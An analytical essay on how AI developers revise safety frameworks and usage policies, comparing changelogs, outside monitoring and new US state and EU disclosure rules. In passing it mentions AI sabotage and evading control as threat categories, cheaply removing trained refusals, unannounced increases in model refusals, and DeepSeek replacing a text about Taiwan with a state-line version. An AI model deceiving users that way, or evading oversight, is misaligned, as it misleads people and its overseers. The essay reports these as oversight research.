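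Trackers also detect many changes that affect only a page's layout. A program that saves the text of a policy page may also save its menus, banners and buttons. On 29 June 2026, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* (2026) recorded one modified sentence when OpenAI had only added a language menu. On 26 July it recorded two modified sentences, although the same record describes the text before and after as identical. ConductAtlas logged changes to three other OpenAI documents that day, also without finding any significant new wording. Four such alerts at once suggest that OpenAI had changed the formatting across its site, or that ConductAtlas had changed its own software.

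ConductAtlas identifies each copy by a hash, as Git does. Different hashes show that two copies differ, but not whether the difference is in a rule or a button. Checking 56 documents twice a day means 40,880 checks a year. If one check in a thousand picked up a stray banner or menu, someone would have to read and dismiss about 41 meaningless changes a year among the real ones.

A tracker's operator can choose which part of a page to save. If the selection is too wide, menu changes count as policy changes, and if it is too narrow, the software misses real edits in footnotes or sidebars. Someone still has to review the results, though some services now leave the first reading to a language model. ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles* has a summary marked as model-generated and "not read by a person". It covers Google's present commitments on oversight, bias and privacy, but a summary made from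 the current text alone cannot mention the weapons pledge, which is no longer on the page.

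## Whether a public record stops silent edits

Logs and archives help people find out what a developer changed. The case for keeping them would be much stronger if they also discouraged developers from changing policies quietly in the first place. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Every change of substance reaches the record.
2. The entry tells readers what mattered about the change.
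3. Somebody reads it while there is still time to object.
4. Being seen costs the developer enough to deter the change.

All four premises have to be true, so modest weaknesses add up. If each held for nine changes in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 66% of changes (0.9⁴), and about a third would escape. These numbers are invented, and real failures probably cluster, since a vague entry also attracts fewer readers. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 are a better guide.

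### Changes that no policy text records

Some edits to policy texts bypass the record. Zhu found nine framework files that developers had replaced while keeping the same address or label. Changes to a model's behaviour are a bigger problem, because a developer can change which subjects its model refuses to discuss without editing any policy, leaving no edit to log.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes from outside. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the research subjects of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 English Wikipedia pages and used a fixed revision of each page, so that any difference in the results would have to come from the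 models. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is also more likely to be caused by the subject than by the wording.

Every two weeks, AI Watchman sends each page to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and instructs them to repeat the text. DeepSeek receives the pages in both English and Chinese. Once a week, AI Watchman also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags violent, sexual or otherwise harmful text. AI Watchman records a refusal when it receives an error code or a reply containing one of a list of phrases, such as "I can't repeat".

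In September 2025 the average refusal rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often, so the method detected a change known to be real. It also detected two increases that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the abortion pages to refusing 20% of them, and GPT-4.1 reached 30% about a week later.

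These percentages are based on few pages. GPT-5's 20% was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and GPT-4.1's 30% was three. Models also don't give the same answer every time, and GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the pages on some dates and refused them on others. Dai and colleagues therefore sent a few of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused the control, a page on skilled workers. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and gave evasive answers the other 12.

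They conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. That seems fair, though the earlier results they compare with came from single attempts, which can miss frequent refusals. GPT-4.1 had not refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular runs, but when they repeated the request 100 times, it refused 75 times. If it had behaved that way all along, a single attempt would still have succeeded a quarter of the time. They describe no repeat test for the Israel pages, so that finding is weaker.

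Dai and colleagues raise two possible political causes from the same period but say they can't tie the changes to either. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion pills, and the war in Gaza was in the news throughout. Dai and colleagues say that randomness or unrelated system updates could also be responsible, and they report no explanation from OpenAI.

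OpenAI's public records don't settle the question. Its usage-policy changelog has no entry between January and October 2025, and it released no new Model Spec between 11 April and 12 September. These gaps don't prove that OpenAI hid anything. GPT-5's refusal messages mentioned dosages and dangerous procedural details, and an updated model could have applied a years-old rule about those more strictly. But a teacher whose history course relied on the model would have noticed the difference and found no log entry explaining it.

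Models' explanations of their refusals are no substitute for a log. GPT-4.1's refusal to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" gave the page's length as one reason, yet the model repeated more than 380 longer pages.

Monitoring from outside also has gaps. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it produced a different text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman doesn't include such replies in its refusal rate. GPT-5 also tends to offer a summary or an edited version, so refusal rates alone may become less informative. Cost is another limit. Dai and colleagues estimate that running the tests weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that repeating the queries to measure random variation could raise this a hundredfold, to over a million dollars.

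A developer could keep a perfect history of its policies and still change its models' behaviour in ways that the history doesn't cover.

### Entries that leave out the important part

In 2023, in version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic divided models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its models were then at ASL-2. It defined ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Elsewhere in the policy, it promised more precisely to define ASL-4 capabilities and design tests for early signs of them before first training an ASL-3 model. This was meant to ensure that the company always had rules for its next model before building it.

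On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, reported the same day that Anthropic had not publicly defined ASL-4 and might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After publication, the company added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4.

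The second reply is accurate but incomplete. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed thresholds that it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, such as the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, but left most of the description of those safeguards for a later update. Obsolete also pointed out that the 2023 promise had covered warning-sign tests as well as thresholds, and that the current policy did not include those tests.

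It is hard to say when the promise lapsed. The spokesperson's answer implies October 2024. In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it was still working on thresholds for ASL-4 and would assess any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. That is weaker than promising to define them before training the model, but none of the eleven items in that version's changelog mentions the difference. The changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, gives a later date. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels and grouping them that way would add needless complexity.

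The March statement is clear and gives a reason, but Anthropic put it in the second sentence of an item about a new commitment and left it off the update page, where most readers would look first. Obsolete originally reported that the version history didn't highlight the removal, and later added that a redline linked on the same page discussed it. That was probably the redline for version 2.2, because it is the only one on Anthropic's list from before that summer and a marked copy of the whole file would include the March entry in its changelog.

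Anthropic can therefore fairly say that it disclosed the change. Even so, a journalist looking for this exact change missed the disclosure at first. In Obsolete's account, the spokesperson cited the October revision instead of the March sentence, which would have been a better answer. The article concluded that a developer should distinguish clarifying a detail from going back on a commitment, and flag the second more prominently.

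OpenAI's log had a worse omission. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, OpenAI dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models, existing models that have been trained further, usually for a narrower purpose. It made the change in the footnote on derived models, and Zhu found that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes covers it.

Further training can change how dangerous a model is. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic assumed that somebody could almost certainly remove a model's trained refusals for less than 1% of the original training cost. OpenAI could argue that most derived models differ trivially from ones it has already tested, and that testing each would take time away from more important models. That may well have been its reason, but readers of its list of changes couldn't evaluate it because OpenAI had left the change out. Whether OpenAI has since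 explained the omission is unconfirmed.

Anyone who read Anthropic's changelog to the end would have found the answer. But someone could read all of OpenAI's list and still be wrong about which models OpenAI had to test, unless they also compared the two versions of its framework.

### Readers who arrive after the decision

Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic documented the change well, with a note on the update page, a changelog entry giving reasons, and a redline. If a good public record is enough to attract timely scrutiny, this change should have received it.

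The change narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which sets out whom Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The main text includes "internal employees", but footnote 11 excludes many of them. Anthropic promises controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but not against "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to such systems or can request temporary access. An engineer who can request one afternoon's access to fix a fault therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, whatever their skills. The earlier exclusion had explicitly covered only state-compromised insiders.

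Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the change publicly on 23 May, nine days after it took effect and one day after the release. He doubted Anthropic's description of it as minor. Outsiders don't know how many employees can get access, and Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He guessed that the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff. If so, he argued, it would also weaken protection against criminal gangs, which often break in by taking over an employee's account and which Anthropic still listed as attackers to stop.

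Greenblatt also disagreed with Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic had argued that jailbreaks matter more than stolen weights for biological and chemical weapons, and that the main danger at its threshold for automated research was sabotage by the AI system itself, not theft. Greenblatt replied that thieves might want the model for other purposes, that it could then spread widely, and that a model that speeds up AI research would also be valuable to less careful developers. He added that ASL-3 security had to be good enough for every model up to the ASL-4 threshold, which he considered a very high bar.

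His most serious suspicion was that Anthropic's security had not met the old standard when the company found that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, since otherwise it would have had little reason to change the standard. He also listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Whether Anthropic answered him publicly is unconfirmed.

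Greenblatt nevertheless praised the update page and Anthropic's explanations of its changes there, and he linked to the page so that others could read the comparison. He thought other companies' safety policies were mostly worse. His criticism depended on Anthropic's good record, and a developer with no redline would have given him much less to criticise. This gives developers a reason not to publish such records.

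The case shows that some people read the record, but not many and not always in time. Obsolete's article on the day of the release mentioned the 14 May revision but not the insider change. When a commenter raised it, the author agreed that it was the more significant retreat. Greenblatt wrote that such criticism took him a lot of time, and that he had left some concerns about AI companies unpublished for this reason. His own criticism appeared after the model's release.

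One participant in the discussion defended late changes, arguing that developers learn most about a risk as they get close to it, so an honest company might sometimes find at the last minute that a rule is stricter than necessary. Greenblatt accepted that a reasonable company might occasionally make such a change, but thought it should count against the company by default, especially without a good explanation, because outsiders have no time to respond. I find his position stronger here, because Anthropic explained why it thought the weaker rule was safe but not why it had to change the rule that week.

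Anthropic's rules gave outsiders little protection against silent edits. In version 2.2, it promised to publish a new text before any changes took effect, so a few hours' notice would have been enough. By version 3.4, it could publish the new text on the day the changes took effect.

### What being seen costs a developer

Version 3.0 of the RSP is the hardest case for the idea that visibility deters companies from weakening their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and it was open about this change, the main one in that version.

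Anthropic had already weakened the pledge in the small print. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its ability to build larger models outpaced its safeguards, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. In a footnote, it stated that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so.

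In version 2.0, Anthropic added a different footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The changelog for that version describes the company as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. None of its eleven items mentions the wider exception, so this change was also incompletely logged.

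Version 3.0 turned the exception into the general approach. According to GovAI's commentary, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did less, but it now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was a collective action problem. If it slowed down while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

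Critics argue that breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that discloses high risk and justifies deployment anyway will attract much less. They add that a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also object that many people had understood the pledge as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them, and that companies that modelled their frameworks on the RSP may now weaken them without adopting the new reporting duties. If only regulation can solve the collective action problem, they say, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

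Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's commentary, shared some of these worries and at first reacted negatively. They became more positive because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, valued the new Risk Reports and Roadmap, and preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. But Williams and Freund noted that the new system still relies largely on self-reporting and that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments.

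Their point about honesty is persuasive as a judgement on February 2026, but it is less helpful to someone who had relied on the pledge since 2023 and learned only then how conditional it had become.

The public record did not deter Anthropic from weakening its policy, but it looks partly successful if the aim was only to deter the company from doing so quietly. Anthropic explained the largest change in version 3.0. However, the new policy also no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and GovAI found no reason given for removing them, according to its commentary.

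Anthropic's argument about bad incentives also applies to changelogs. If admitting that a model is dangerous hurts a company, the company will be slow to admit it. Similarly, a company that would be hurt by admitting it had weakened a rule will be tempted to call the change a clarification. Making openly announced changes more damaging to the company can therefore make an incomplete changelog entry more attractive, unless readers are likely to catch it.

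Criticism sometimes leads to corrections. In April 2026, 37 days after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic issued version 3.1 because readers had found two passages unclear. One of the edits stated that the company could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. This was already true under version 3.0, and the edit did not restore the earlier obligation to pause. Anthropic also put the White House commitments back on its website after a watchdog noticed that they were gone, but OpenAI did not restore its ban on "military and warfare" uses after The Intercept reported its removal. In these few cases, developers reversed or clarified an edit when they gave up little by doing so, and kept the changes they had made for a business or strategic reason.

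A handful of documented cases can't settle whether a public record stops silent edits, partly because they inevitably leave out the edits it prevented. If a public log persuades a manager to drop a planned edit, journalists have nothing to report. The cases show that a record doesn't always deter silent edits, but not how often it does.

### Preventing an edit and being able to date it

The evidence supports a more limited claim than the four premises were meant to establish. A good record rarely prevents an edit, but it lets others detect and date it. The table compares how well each practice does this. The last row covers changes in behaviour without a change in text.

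| Practice | What changed? | When? | Why? | Earlier wording? | How would a reader learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update log, changelog and redlines (Anthropic's RSP) | Usually clear, though the two logs differ and some headings mislead | Effective date for every version | Reasons for many changes | All versions since 1.0 on Anthropic's list | By checking the page; news post for 3.0 |
| Numbered versions with one list of changes (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework) | Incomplete list | "Last updated" date | General aims | 2023 text unconfirmed on OpenAI's site | Announcement |
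| Changelog on the policy page (OpenAI's usage policies) | Often only the subject | One date per entry, sometimes publication and sometimes effect | Rarely | Previous version only | By checking the page; 30 days' notice and sign-up form in 2026 |
| Dated versions on GitHub (OpenAI's Model Spec) | Every word, by comparison; notes sometimes omit the direction | Release date in the address | Sometimes, in separate posts | Complete since February 2025 | Blog post or release notes for most releases |
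| Overwritten page (Google's AI Principles) | Only from outside copies or old posts | No date on the page | General reasons in a separate post | 2018 post and outsiders' copies | Blog post for the revision; press for the dropped pledges |
| No policy text (model refusals) | Only from repeated tests | Within about two weeks, if someone is testing | Guesswork | Old replies, if someone saved them | Researchers or users |

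Publishing a policy on GitHub comes closest to preventing silent edits, because anyone with a copy of the history could catch a developer who rewrites it. But this protects only the old text, and the developer can still publish a weaker version.

Readers noticed some changes much sooner than others. They knew about the end of the pause pledge on the day Anthropic announced it. Greenblatt published his criticism of the insider footnote after nine days. Obsolete reported the loss of the ASL-4 promise 52 days after Anthropic recorded it in the changelog, and seven months after the October 2024 revision that the spokesperson cited. The delay depended a lot on the quality of the changelog entry, so better entries are worth asking for even if they don't change what developers decide.

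Dates also show the order of events, which people need to know before they can ask about the motive for a change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required the company to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation. The insider footnote changed eight days before the first model that needed ASL-3 protections. Neither sequence proves a motive, since developers also find faults in a rule when they are about to apply it.

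To find out whether Anthropic complied with its own security standard in May 2025, an auditor would need the dated versions of the policy, the date the company concluded that Opus 4 might require ASL-3, and a record of the protections it had on that day. No changelog includes the last two, but the dated versions do show which standard applied. A security plan that ignored every employee with temporary access to the weights would have fallen short of the policy on 13 May and satisfied that part of it on 15 May. Someone with only the current text could not tell that the plan had ever been inadequate.

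## Laws and codes that require developers to record changes

Anthropic began publishing redlines and OpenAI began publishing changelogs voluntarily. Since 2025, the EU and three American states have turned parts of these practices into obligations. The states require large developers that change their safety frameworks to publish the new version and a reason for the change. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to keep a changelog, though mostly for a regulator to read.

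### The 30-day rule in three states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on safety frameworks apply to "large frontier developers". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models were trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

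California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on its website, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days.

Section 22757.12(b) does not require a redline, a list of changes, a version number or a date. Section 22757.12 also does not require the developer to keep the previous text, online or offline. It is unconfirmed whether another section of the Act requires this, or whether legislators have amended section 22757.12 since December 2025.

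The section's retention rule covers only redactions. A developer may black out parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. If a developer publishes a 20-page framework with one page blacked out and replaces it a year later, then on a literal reading it must keep the blacked-out page but may delete the 19 public pages.

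The 30 days run from the modification, so a developer could work under a new rule for a month before outsiders can read it. It might approve a model's release under the new wording while its website still shows the old one. It is unclear whether that would breach the separate duty to comply with the framework. Anthropic's own rule is stricter than the law because it requires a new version of the RSP to be published on or before its effective date.

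The California Legislature also set no minimum content for the justification, so "we clarified the wording" might be enough. But the same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a real weakening a clarification would therefore run some risk. The rule would be harder to apply to a developer that left the change out of its account altogether, because it covers only statements, though a misleadingly incomplete account might count.

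New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same rule. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and its final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

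The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's 30-day rule and five-year retention of redacted information, and it also has no rule on keeping old versions. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A more general framework needs revising less often when the developer's practices change. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to consider further publication duties, including sending frameworks to the office. If the office used that power, the state could keep its own archive of old versions, even if developers deleted theirs from their websites. It is unconfirmed whether the office has issued any rules.

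Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028 under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which has the same revenue test, 30-day rule and five-year rule on redactions.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the 30-day rule. To do this properly, the auditor needs the earlier text to see whether the framework changed during the year and whether any change was material. The Act entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. Illinois therefore comes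 closest to making developers keep old versions, although the Act never mentions them.

The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". This could mean one particular model, so that the duty for a model withdrawn in 2031 would end in 2036, or it could mean any frontier model, so that the duty would last until five years after the developer stops deploying them.

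All three states can fine a developer that fails to publish a required document or to follow its own framework. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a customer who discovers an unpublished change has no claim under either Act. Gallagher gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation and considers it far too small. Anthropic would earn that much in under half an hour at the annual revenue of almost $20 billion that Gallagher cites.

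The state rules may not last, because the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher found no federal requirement for safety frameworks in the proposal to replace those laws.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can choose to meet the obligations by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the obligations.

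Measure 1.3 of the chapter requires a signatory to include a changelog with "any update" of its framework, describing how and why the framework has changed and giving a version number and the date of the change. The measure makes no exception for small changes, so an edit to a footnote needs an entry. OpenAI's April 2025 list of changes, which left out the footnote on derived models, would not have met this requirement.

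A signatory must also reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, which can include a serious incident or near miss. The assessment must cover any cases where the company did not follow its framework, and why. Anthropic voluntarily published a list of such cases in October 2024, but signatories do not have to publish theirs.

Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, gets access to the unredacted framework and every update within five business days of confirmation. A text is confirmed once it has the approvals the company's own procedures require.

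The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish a summarised version of the framework and its updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The measure sets no deadline for the summary and does not require it to include the changelog, so a company could keep a thorough record of its revisions without the public being able to read it.

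Measure 10.1 sets the chapter's longest retention period, but its list of documents does not name old versions of the framework. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Under a separate provision, signatories must keep track of their processes, measures and "key decisions" so that they can prove they followed the chapter. Old frameworks would probably be part of that proof, but the provision sets no retention period.

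The Code itself has no penalties, but under the AI Act the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that broke only the changelog rule might still argue that it had met the Act's obligations in another way. When the Code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. It is unconfirmed whether the list of signatories has changed since.

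Suppose the invented developer has signed the EU chapter, and its board approves the change from "We test every model before release" to "We test every major model before release" on Tuesday 1 February 2028. The AI Office must have access to the new text, with a changelog describing the edit, by Tuesday 8 February. The American public may have to wait until 2 March for the new framework and a justification, and will not be given the old sentence or shown which word was added. If the developer decides that the edit is not material, it does not have to give Americans a justification.

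| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028, for frameworks | On signing |
| Trigger | Material modification | Material modification | Material modification | Any update |
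| What the developer must produce | New text and justification | New text and justification | New text and justification | Changelog, version number and date |
| Who gets it, and when | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The AI Office, within five business days; the public may get a summary |
| Duty to keep old frameworks | None in section 22757.12 | None | None stated, though auditors need them | Not named in the ten-year rule |
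| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act |

### What "material" leaves to the developer

Neither the New York Act nor the Illinois Act defines "material", and it is unconfirmed whether California's does. The developer therefore makes the first decision about whether a change is material and so needs a justification. An outsider who disagrees has to persuade an attorney general to act.

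Real disputes suggest how that could go. In May 2025, before any of these laws applied, Anthropic described its change to the footnote on insiders as minor, while Greenblatt suspected that it exempted a large share of the technical staff. Under the 30-day rule, a company that sincerely held Anthropic's view could have changed the footnote without publishing a reason. (Anthropic did publish its reasons.)

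In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered the safeguards in OpenAI's framework against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler thought the text was clear. If OpenAI now edited the passage to match its reading, it could call the edit a clarification that changed nothing, while its critics would say it removed a safeguard. The statutes provide no test for deciding which description is correct.

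Google's framework similarly commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher's organisation, The Midas Project, asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that those for the older model applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. Google did not claim that the increase was immaterial, but outsiders could not tell whether the company thought the update had triggered its own rule. A state law that depends on the word "material" will leave them in the same position.

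The statutes also limit what can be material by defining a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, that means a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Mass manipulation, which OpenAI stopped treating as a critical risk in April 2025, would not fit easily into that definition, so a developer could argue that a similar deletion today needed no justification. Under the EU chapter, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must consider, the same deletion would need a changelog entry and would probably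 conflict with the chapter itself.

All three states require the framework to describe how the developer will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger updates. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by defining "material" in that description, for example with Zhu's six-part test. It would then have to comply with its own definition.

### Anthropic's separate compliance framework

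A company can also decide which document the rule applies to. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, to meet the new law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. The framework covers how the company evaluates and reduces risks from cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident.

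The legal duties to publish, justify and comply therefore apply to the compliance framework. If the RSP is not part of Anthropic's statutory framework, SB 53 did not require the company to justify any of the five versions it issued between February and July 2026, even version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic published and logged all five anyway. No court has ruled on whether the two documents can be separated this cleanly. The ban on misleading statements may apply to both, because it covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

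Gallagher argues that this arrangement makes only the vague promises binding, not the detailed ones. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, so an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would probably find that it had. Gallagher expects other companies to copy the approach because the developer with the strongest reputation for safety has used it.

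Anthropic distinguishes between legal requirements and best practice. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), it also explained why it had endorsed SB 53. It thinks developers should be transparent about how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it approved of the flexibility the law gives them in carrying out safety measures.

There is a reasonable case for keeping a developer's statutory framework separate from its voluntary policy. A developer can be fined for breaking any commitment in the statutory framework, so having to use its most ambitious policy for this purpose would give it a reason to weaken that policy. But Anthropic loosened the RSP two months after publishing its compliance framework, so keeping them separate did not preserve the old promises. The company gave other reasons for that change, and nobody can know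 whether it would have loosened the RSP more under legal pressure.

Dividing commitments between two documents makes Anthropic's revisions harder to follow, whatever its motive. Version 3.0 of the RSP stopped covering nuclear risks, which were in the compliance framework Anthropic had published in December. Someone who read only the RSP would conclude that Anthropic had given up on them, while someone who read only the compliance framework would not learn that anything had changed. Zhu found that security-audit commitments also moved from one document to the other, which causes the same problem. Anthropic keeps a public list of RSP versions, but it is unconfirmed whether it keeps one for the compliance framework. Soon after the framework was published, one reader complained that the file was hard to download or copy from, which would also make it harder for outsiders to preserve.

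It is unconfirmed which document OpenAI uses as its framework under SB 53, or whether the safeguards it published on 18 November 2026 modify that document. If they do, and OpenAI adopted them that day, SB 53 required it to publish the modified framework and a justification by 18 December.

### Usage policies, model specifications and general web pages

None of the three state laws has a rule on revising usage policies. They require a transparency report whenever a developer, including a smaller frontier developer, deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on the model's use. Old reports would therefore record the main usage rules at each release. But a developer that rewrote its usage policy between releases, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it removed the ban on military uses, would not have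 to provide a report, notice or justification under these laws. The laws also don't require developers to keep old reports online.

Model specifications get more attention in Europe. The EU chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report before placing each model on the market. The report must specify how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should prioritise instructions, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt. When the company updates the report, it must add a changelog, a version number and a date, and give the AI Office access within five business days. The Office could then receive the kind of history that the public lacks for most system prompts.

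However, this record has gaps. A company must update the report when something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, so it can change a system prompt several times between updates. The chapter also allows a company to supply its specification as a link. If the link leads to a page that always shows the latest text, as the main address of OpenAI's Model Spec does, the linked text can change after the date of the report. A link to one of OpenAI's dated releases would avoid this.

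The rules are weakest for general web pages. Neither the state laws nor the EU chapter requires a developer to date, log or archive a page of principles or voluntary commitments. A false claim about catastrophic risk on such a page could break the state rules on misleading statements, but deleting a promise is not in itself a false claim. If Google made its February 2025 revision of the AI Principles today, the 30-day rule would apply only if the pledges it removed were also part of its safety framework.

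## The proposal that every safety-relevant policy keep a dated public history

The state laws and the EU code leave large gaps in the public record. A broader rule would require developers to keep a dated public history of every safety-relevant policy. Several people have asked for parts of such a rule, mostly for safety frameworks, but hardly anyone has asked for all of it.

### Proposals about safety frameworks

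Zhu makes the most specific proposal, an "enumeration duty" to be added to the laws on publishing frameworks. A developer that revised its framework would have to list each material change to a commitment and the direction of that change, in a form that readers could check against the text. Zhu would also accept a redline. California already requires a justification, but a justification can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed.

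The proposal is based on a study by Zhu, who counted 392 material changes in eight policy revisions by six developers. Zhu included only revisions for which the developer had published some account of the changes. The developers fully announced 140 of the changes (36%), partly announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). They fully announced 48% of the changes that strengthened a commitment but only 30% of those that weakened one.

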